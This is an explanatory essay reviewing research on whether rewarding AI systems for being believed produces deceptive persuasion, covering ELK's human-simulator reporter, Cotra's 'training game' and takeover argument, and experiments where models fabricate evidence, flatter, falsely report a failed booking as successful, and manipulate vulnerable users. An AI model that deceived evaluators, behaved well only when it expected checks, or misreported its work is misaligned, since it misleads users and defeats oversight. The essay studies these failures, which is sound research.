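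The models had fabricated evidence before this training too, but judges often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it was more convincing. One model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The models' programs also became more tangled, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the answer key. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its errors were easier to spot.

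Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the misleading behavior comes from rewarding what judges believe, and it supports the view that checkable rewards help. The study used models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which are small by current standards, and gave judges little time. The short deadlines may have been realistic, though, since the group notes that people who rate chatbots online often spend about a minute.

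### Premise 3: outgrowing the evaluator

Evans and colleagues compare the extreme of this trend to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The claim is true, but the hunter-gatherer cannot confirm it and has some reason to find it absurd. A system that knew much more than its evaluators would often have a true answer that sounds less plausible to them than the alternatives.

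Experiments can only approximate the case where evaluators lack the knowledge to judge an answer, however long they have. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, preferences for the truth weakened as misconceptions got harder, which fits the argument's premise. But the judges in the study by Wen and colleagues failed mainly because they had too little time. People without a time limit had already established the correct answers. More money and patience would have solved that problem, but they won't help evaluators who lack the knowledge.

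*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about an evaluator in that position. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. It searches through sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

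The natural response is to improve the evaluators along with the systems. People could install more cameras or ask other AI systems to explain what is going on, and some researchers propose having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest and would help people learn new science, but reply that training a network may still be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than producing explanations people can understand. For example, a future network might predict how a protein folds, but one that could also explain the folding to people would cost far more to train. A developer with a fixed budget would then have a system with information its evaluators lack.

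That reply describes how improving the evaluators could fail, but gives no estimate of how likely that is. The three researchers look for worst cases and reject any method for which they can imagine a plausible failure. Checking finished work is often easier than producing it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have found. Evaluators could therefore remain competent judges well after a system surpasses them at the work itself. The premise looks strong where an answer's quality becomes clear late or never, as with advice on a thirty-year investment, and weak where a good explanation lets people see for themselves whether the answer is right.

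### Premise 4: a general goal or local habits

Even if training rewards a model for being believed rather than for being right on some questions, the model might learn only a few tricks, such as quoting a statistic or sounding sure of itself. The argument works only if the model learns the general goal of getting people to believe what it says.

Christiano and colleagues explain why one might emerge. To find out whether the diamond is really there, the vault's owners could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal understanding to answer questions in plain language. They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well in that training:

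- The direct translator works out what the AI itself has concluded about the diamond and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

When people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the AI knows something the video doesn't show. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people make mistakes when labelling the training examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. Since the labels come from people, Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

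The human simulator predicts what people believe but does not try to change it. Persuasion begins when a planner searches for actions that such a reporter will describe as safe. The planner will then favour whatever would convince people that the diamond is safe, including tampering with the camera. A language model could combine both roles, because it can predict how a reader will take a sentence and choose which sentence to write.

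Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce an honest reporter, since the AI already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that they couldn't find a training method that guaranteed an honest reporter. *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to give extra reward to reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would mostly ignore that state. But a reporter could earn the extra reward without becoming honest by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

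#### Whether reward becomes the goal

Another objection is that a model doesn't necessarily come to want what training rewards. In the discussion under *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that reward strengthens whichever internal computations led to the rewarded action. What a model learns therefore depends on which computations were active at the time, and it may not learn to exploit a flaw in the reward. On this view, training could produce a model that reports honestly even though the people supplying the reward couldn't judge honesty in every case.

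In the invented example, saying what will be accepted scores higher than telling the truth, but training can strengthen that policy only if the model sometimes follows it. A model that almost always answered truthfully at the start of training might be rewarded for truthful answers thousands of times without ever producing a falsehood that would have scored higher.

Actual models already have tendencies that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and the models studied by Wen and colleagues fabricated evidence before training made their fabrications convincing. Models probably learn these tendencies from text in which people flatter and bluff. Cotra adds that it would be risky to count on training that is powerful enough to produce a transformative system failing to find a strategy that reliably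 earns more reward.

The evidence for a general goal is still thin. In Wen and colleagues' study, incorrect programs passed tests that the judges wrote and the model had never seen, so the model had learned something broader than how to pass two particular tests. But it was still writing programs for people to test. In the marketplace study, the trained model's bad habits appeared in other settings, but in a much weaker form. Tricks that transfer a little would produce both results. A general goal would have to appear across tasks where different tricks work, and neither experiment tested for that.

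### Premise 5: surviving more training

Developers keep training a model after they first train it. They look for bad behaviour and train against it, and honesty is one of the things they reward. If a model acquired persuasion as a goal early in training, that goal might not last.

Cotra argues that the incentive would remain. In her scenario, Alex becomes capable enough to understand that it is a machine learning model, how its developers train it, and which biases its evaluators have. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades. Alex could earn more reward by "playing the training game" than by simply being honest. This means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who assign the reward, and disregarding what they intended whenever that earns more reward. In most situations this would look like excellent behaviour, because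 excellent behaviour usually earns the most reward.

Alex would still gain by playing the training game under the usual remedies. If the company hired more thoughtful evaluators, Alex would gain by finding the mistakes that thoughtful people make. It would also gain by learning to recognize any traps the company set in which lying seemed to bring more reward. Cotra concludes that honesty could at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if the training contained no situation in which Alex could see that deception would bring more reward.

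To test this, suppose that experts in the invented example investigate some of the uncheckable questions thoroughly enough to settle them, then give 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. If the models can't predict which questions the experts will pick, honesty scores better when the experts investigate more than one in six. If they investigate a quarter, an honest model averages 0.70 on the uncheckable questions, while one that always gives the well-made falsehood averages 0.60. But a model that can predict which questions the experts will investigate, and tells the truth only on those, averages 0.85.

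So training for honesty can work without perfect evaluators, as long as the model can't predict when somebody will check. Cotra's conclusion depends on a model that often can. Experiments by Sharma and colleagues are also somewhat encouraging. When they added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the preference model scored, it selected more truthful answers. An ideal preference model that always favoured truth did better still. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the answers it selected were sycophantic, against about 75% for the ordinary preference model. Even the ideal one had to choose among answers from a model instructed to flatter, so these results measure how well preference models select answers, not how ingrained the habit of flattery is.

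Developers also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in earlier research. On their own models, it did little better than chance at spotting the incorrect programs. They tested only one kind of probe on small models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted deception will also find deception that ordinary training produces.

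Rewarding honesty could even backfire. If developers reward a model for saying only what it believes, while raters still reward a falsehood, the model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it is one reason they prefer to judge AI systems by truth instead of honesty. But their standard brings back the original difficulty, since somebody has to decide what is true.

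A more capable system could write better falsehoods and predict checks more accurately, but it could also explain surprising truths well enough for people to accept them. In the invented example, greater capability might raise the falsehood's 80% or the truth's 60%, and the premise holds only if the falsehood's figure stays higher.

A persistent incentive is different from a persistent goal. Cotra's argument is mostly about the incentive, which would push each new round of training towards persuasion even if the previous round had removed it. A particular goal would resist removal only if the model did something more, such as behaving well whenever it expected correction. Cotra comes close to describing this when she argues that punishing a failed attempt to seize control would probably make Alex more patient. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she expects an eventual takeover even if developers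 test for unintended behaviour and modify training to eliminate it, unless they switch to a different strategy. But she reaches that conclusion by reasoning about a simplified scenario in which the company takes only basic precautions. No experiment described here has shown a belief-shaping goal outlasting serious efforts to remove it.

### Two routes to a belief-shaping goal

There are two ways a system could come to pursue persuasion, and they need different amounts of this argument.

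Training could make persuasion a terminal goal, one the system pursues for its own sake. This might happen if the successful answers across thousands of tasks had little in common except that they convinced somebody. But training would have to single out persuasion from everything else that came with it. When a rater accepts a correct and helpful answer, the answer has changed a belief, but it has also earned a high score, pleased somebody and been true. The system could come to value any of these, and the reward doesn't distinguish persuasion from the others.

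On the instrumental route, the system wants something else and persuades people because doing so helps it get that. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if people believe what you tell them. An assistant that wants high scores, for example, needs raters to think well of its answers. Cotra argues similarly that most motives would lead Alex to seek control once human control weakened. The instrumental route is the easier of the two to reach because it requires only that the system has some lasting goal and understands that people's beliefs affect its chances of achieving it. Training doesn't have to instil any special interest in beliefs.

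Being believed is useful for honest purposes too. A medical assistant that wanted its patients to recover would want them to believe its diagnosis, but a false diagnosis would usually hinder their recovery. An AI system that valued persuasion as a means to another goal would therefore prefer it to truth only when that goal could be achieved without accurate beliefs, as higher sales or ratings sometimes can.

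A system that valued persuasion for its own sake might accept a lower rating to keep persuading people, while one that persuaded only to raise its rating would not. The studies by Sharma and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did not test for this difference, because whatever persuaded the evaluator also earned the reward. Rewarding a model for how much it changes people's beliefs, rather than for ratings or sales, comes closer to reinforcing persuasion itself.

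## What happens when models are trained to change beliefs

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to persuade. One model played a prosecutor and argued historical criminal cases to another model, which played the juror. The prosecutor earned a reward for raising the juror's confidence that the defendant was guilty, whether or not the defendant had committed the crime.

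### The courtroom experiment

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. Over three rounds, the prosecutor chooses what to present and writes arguments of about 500 words, and after each round the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. The fixed list makes fabrication much easier to measure. In an open debate a model can bring in facts from anywhere, but here a witness who isn't on the list is an invented witness. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The reward was

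$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's confidence in guilt at the start, μ₃ is the confidence after the third round, and r_f is a score for laying out the answer correctly. Apart from that score, the reward is simply belief shift.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The "neutral" juror started at 50% confidence in guilt, while the "stubborn" one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming proof. Training ran for 100 steps, using an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same case and strengthens the ones that scored best.

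The prosecutor was told to make conviction as likely as possible, but its instructions also included the sentence "Be honest about what you present." The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave out evidence, but that any evidence it revealed would be true. This made the juror easy to deceive, because it had little reason to doubt an invented witness and there was no defence lawyer to challenge one.

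### What the prosecutors learned

Training made both prosecutors far more convincing to the stubborn juror.

| Prosecutor | Belief shift before and after training | Juror's average final confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49, 0.86 | 59%, 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37, 0.86 | 47%, 96% |

Training also increased the prosecutors' fabricated claims against the stubborn juror from about one per game to more than six. After training, nearly every game Qwen3-4B played against that juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror.

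In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and surveillance video from a public house. The video could not have existed, since the court records used here end in 1913. The model also told the juror that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Wei and colleagues call this second tactic belief coercion, which means dictating what the listener should conclude.

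The researchers used a language model to check every game for 42 persuasion strategies, classing 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies either distort the facts, for example with false information, or coerce the listener, for example with threats. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. This increase is much smaller than the one in fabrications because each strategy counts only once per game, however often the prosecutor used it. People who reviewed the checking model's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

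The false claims also appeared outside the courtroom. Wei and colleagues tested the trained prosecutors in two scenarios from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a tired patient. Neither model had trained on these scenarios, yet both made substantially more false claims than before their courtroom training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. The models had therefore learned something more general than how to invent courtroom witnesses. The nutrition test was narrow, though, because its 28 games were all built from the same five facts.

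### Why fabrication was rewarded

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which strategies the reward favoured. A strong case persuades the juror whatever the prosecutor does, so they adjusted for the case, the model and the type of prompt. For example, if the juror usually finished a case at 70% but finished at 80% in a game where the prosecutor invented a witness, the extra 10 points would count in favour of inventing witnesses.

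Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger belief shifts. Logical appeal was also associated with larger shifts, as was anchoring, which means setting an early reference point for the listener. These correlations don't prove that any one strategy caused the juror to move. The prosecutor got the same reward for moving the juror by 20 points whether it used logic or an imaginary witness, so training could strengthen whichever strategy was easier to find. Invention has an advantage here because a prosecutor who runs out of real evidence can still make some up.

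A persuader can also succeed without saying anything false. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts 30. If the prosecutor instead uses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, and truthfully reports the results, the judge convicts all 60, because half of the flagged defendants are guilty. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the theory to design a reward and trained a 3-billion-parameter model until its persuasive ability was comparable to that of much larger models.

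In the example, the judge ends up 50% confident that each of 60 defendants is guilty and certain that the other 40 are innocent, which averages 30%, the same as the judge's starting belief. If a rational listener's starting belief is right on average, persuasion can't change the listener's average belief. So if 10% had been the right starting belief for the Old Bailey cases, an ideal juror would have averaged 10% at the end, but the actual one averaged 96%. Either its starting belief was much too low for these cases or it was much too trusting, which its instructions encouraged.

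### Rewards closer to commercial ones

Companies are more likely to train a model on sales, votes or user ratings than on a juror's reported confidence. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated three such markets. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote advertisements for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. The model wrote two versions of each, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different life stories, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

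The table shows the text-feedback results. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of head-to-head contests, so the gain is the number of percentage points above 50%. The last column shows the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Market and model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% |
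| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, a 188.6% increase that is the paper's most striking figure. One of those posts gave the death toll from a bombing as 80, when the figure in the source article was 78 or more. Misleading content rose in five of the six rows, but Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. This is good evidence that competing for an audience can, but doesn't always, make a model less truthful.

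The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners described only by facts such as age and income, the models again became more popular and misrepresentation in sales again rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Even the largest increases in the table are far smaller than those in the courtroom, where the models came to fabricate something in nearly every game against the stubborn juror. The courtroom models were trained for longer and argued for three rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

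#### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the thumbs-up, a reward that many chatbots already collect. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on conversations that simulated users had rated. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

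The researchers then made most users harder to exploit. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and would reward the assistant for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

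Language models played the users and generated their ratings, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough to cause the problem, and the 2% result supports them. That result also means that a developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss the problem.

### Whether the models recognised their own fabrications

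A fabricated claim could be a lie, or the model could have mistaken it for part of the evidence. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor model at three stages of training (steps 0, 50 and 100), then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true.

They asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence and judged the claim. In the other, it saw the conversation up to the moment before the fabrication, and the judge then interrupted the prosecutor with a question that the model had to answer truthfully. In one case, about a man killed in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

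Fabrications from later in training were easier to spot, which suggests that they had become more blatant. Yet later versions of the prosecutors were worse than earlier ones at spotting the same fabrications, and every version did worse when questioned in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications were hallucinations, meaning that the model did not recognise that it had made something up. Evans and colleagues had warned that rewarding honesty and persuasion together could train a model to believe convenient falsehoods. Here the model's judgement got worse even though training did not reward honesty.

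However, every claim in the probe was false, so a model that had merely become more likely to answer "true" in general would have produced the same result. Training a prosecutor to sound certain might well have that effect.

A further experiment suggests that poor recognition of fabrications wasn't the main cause. While training prosecutors to persuade, Wei and colleagues also trained them to tell fabricated statements from true ones. These prosecutors became almost perfect at identifying fabrications when asked, but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. They may not have used the skill while they argued. Even so, the result fits indifference to truth better than confusion about it, because a confused model should have used fewer misaligned strategies once it could tell the difference.

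Williams and colleagues let their trained assistant reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the conversation to do so. They call this "motivated reasoning". They had trained the model only on its replies, so the justifications emerged without any training on private reasoning. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

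### Attempts to keep persuasion honest

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which strategies it may use. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions they also trained the prosecutors beforehand on 614 "clean" games, in which the checking model had found no misconduct. These games came either from the prosecutor itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game before any training on belief shift.

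| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These gains faded once the reward for belief shift drove training, though the prosecutors trained on GPT-5.4-mini's games still behaved somewhat better. The models identified the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning but used them in their arguments anyway.

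Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy in a game, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's confidence by more than 30 points. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. But belief shift improved by only 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% when the models were trained without the penalty. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's clean games gave a better result, reducing misaligned strategies by 72.1% and 60.5% and improving belief shift by 31.0% and 48.5%.

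The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counted each strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that had invented one witness could invent five more without a larger penalty. Penalizing each false claim might reduce distortion more, but it would also give the prosecutor a stronger incentive to use falsehoods that the checking model couldn't detect.

Williams and colleagues ran into that problem when they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of it. The model scored better on safety tests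 but kept giving harmful advice to vulnerable users.

#### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Another approach is to reward the speaker according to whether the listener ends up closer to the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues provide a measure for this, which they call belief misalignment:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

φ lists the true facts, each coded as 1 or 0. The listener's beliefs before and after the conversation are b₀ and bₙ, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. The double bars add up the listener's errors across all the facts. Suppose one message from a seller raises a buyer's confidence that a house has a garage from 50% to 90%. If there is no garage, the buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and the score is +0.4. If there is one, the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 and the score is −0.4. A reward for belief shift would be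 the same in both cases.

They used this measure to compare eight models, without telling any of them to deceive. On average, models misled listeners in about 26% of their turns. The effect of ordinary training for helpfulness depended on the task. In the house sale, where exaggeration helps the seller, the standard assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version without that training scored 0.20. In the nutrition task, the same kind of training cut the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.44 to 0.13.

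When Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to minimise belief misalignment in the house sale, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard assistant version. Its task success was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Honesty improved greatly and persuasion declined moderately, but the training depended on knowing the truth about all five features of the house, and a developer has no such list of facts for investment advice or a political argument.

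### Model jurors and human ones

In most of these experiments, the listener was a language model. El and Zou tested one of their results with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The gain was similar to that with simulated customers, so a model trained to persuade other models can also become more persuasive to people. But these people were choosing between advertisements, and a juror who weighs three rounds of argument may be harder to simulate.

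Other research gives reasons for doubt. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum whose members state an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. The models had to predict which replies had done so. Their agreement with the members ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Members were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

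Models can also be easy to mislead. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), three rounds of misleading argument reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult knowledge test from 56% to 27%. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models asserted that the Earth is flat after persistent persuasion. Larger models and those that reason before answering tend to resist persuasion better, according to research reviewed in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), so a different juror might have rewarded fabrication less.

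Wei and colleagues also tested their remedies with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found similar effects, so the results are less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. This is weaker evidence about people, because Chen and colleagues found that models agree with one another considerably more than they agree with humans. A human juror would surely have questioned the surveillance video. People might still accept subtler inventions, which experiments with human listeners can test directly.

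The models trained to persuade were also small. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues saw it in one with 27 billion, but neither group trained a leading model this way. It is therefore unclear whether more capable models could persuade with less fabrication or whether their fabrications would only be harder to detect.

### A learned strategy or a goal

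The courtroom training changed how the models persuade, and the change carried over to new subjects. This partly supports the premise that training instils more than habits specific to the training task. But the seller and the nutritionist, like the prosecutor, were told to persuade someone, so the transfer tests show how the trained models persuade under instruction, which partly reflects obedience. If someone asked the trained prosecutor to summarise the evidence for a historian, with nobody to convince, it might do so accurately. If it still slanted the summary towards guilt, that would be better evidence that it has a goal of shaping beliefs.

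No one instructed the assistant in the study by Williams and colleagues to manipulate anyone, so its behaviour is closer to a preference. Its harmful habits also carried over to some settings where it hadn't been trained. But it manipulated the users who rewarded manipulation and gave sound advice to those who rewarded sound advice. An assistant that had learned to seek good ratings would behave this way, whereas one that valued changing people's minds for its own sake would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

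## Whether the truth is easier to argue for

In the courtroom experiment, invented witnesses worked because the juror had instructions to trust whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed. Other listeners may be harder to fool. If true claims generally persuade people better than false ones, a system whose only goal is to change beliefs will mostly tell the truth, and its values would matter much less.

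This argument needs three conditions. Better evidence must be available for true claims than for false ones. Listeners must be able to tell good evidence from bad, by checking it or by already knowing something about the subject. And rivals must be able to respond, so that they can expose falsehoods the listener missed. A good rival can partly make up for a listener who can't check, and a careful listener may not need a rival. But if nobody can catch a falsehood, the better evidence for the truth hardly matters, because a persuader can invent even stronger evidence.

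Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, give reasons to expect that the truth is easier to argue for and reasons to expect that it isn't. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones, which should favour true claims. But an argument can be compelling without good evidence, and a persuader that ignores the truth has more arguments to choose from, because it can use false statements as well as all the true ones available to an honest persuader.

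### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against the theory. The analysis included only people who started between 25 and 75, so their confidence had room to rise or fall. The table gives the average change in confidence, in points.

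| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.8 | 11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and the fall did not differ significantly. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air, and the participant ended 99% confident.

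The averages don't show one difference that favours the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the model argue against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard it argue for their theory. Small shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes, but they noticed this pattern only after the fact and call for more research.

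Participants also liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. This may be because they had chosen theories they half believed, so arguing against those theories challenged their judgement. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training would favour arguing for conspiracy theories.

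#### Restricting the model to accurate arguments

The third experiment is the best evidence that the truth is easier to argue for. The instruction to use only accurate arguments barely changed how well the model argued against conspiracy theories but greatly weakened its arguments for them. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really do so. It often began by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it presented the facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points.

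The averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the remaining conversations, where the model did argue for the theory. This rise was still a significant 3.2 points smaller than the drop the model achieved when arguing against comparable theories. (The paper describes the 8-point rise as a 67% reduction from the standard model's effect, but its averages fit better with about 67% of the effect remaining.)

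The truth had an advantage only when an instruction discouraged the model from making things up. A fact-checking model rated the accuracy of the standard GPT-4o's claims at 77 out of 100 when GPT-4o supported conspiracy theories and 89 when it opposed them, but the two sets of arguments were about equally persuasive.

Accurate claims could mislead too. When the model was told to be accurate, the two sides' claims scored 90 and 91, yet it still increased belief in conspiracy theories. It did this by paltering, for example by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context, so a listener who checked each statement would have found little wrong.

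After the conversations in which the AI supported a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. This is some evidence that rivals can undo a dishonest persuader's work. But the correction came immediately, everyone received it, and the researchers vouched for it. Outside an experiment, a rival may never learn what the AI told someone in private.

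### Whether listeners can tell

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect test, since a few turn out to be true and people have strong feelings about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, chosen because people find them hard. Each had one right answer and one wrong one, and students in a preliminary study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

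Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that true answers were easier to argue for. The advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. One plausible reason is that people without a firm view have nothing to compare the assistant's argument with.

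They also varied the assistant's track record and whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants went along with assistants that had always been right or always been wrong.

| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |

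A record of false claims made an assistant much less persuasive when people received feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was no less persuasive than one that had been right. A persuader that deals with the same people repeatedly therefore has a reason to be truthful, as long as they eventually find out who was right.

But a good record also makes a later falsehood more believable. In the first experiment, an assistant gave 24 participants four right answers and then argued for a wrong one. Their confidence moved towards the wrong answer by about 46 points on average. The sample was small, and participants were probably easy to sway because the last question was the one they had felt least sure about. Even so, a persuader could benefit from telling the truth whenever people will learn the answer and using falsehoods only when they won't.

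### More claims and less accuracy

Whether a conclusion is true is separate from whether the claims supporting it are true. For example, someone can defend a sensible policy with made-up statistics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined the supporting claims. In its three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to adopt one of 707 political positions.

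The models received one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Reframing the issue to suit the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

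*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint, used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but models told to focus on facts made more inaccurate claims.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence |
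|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

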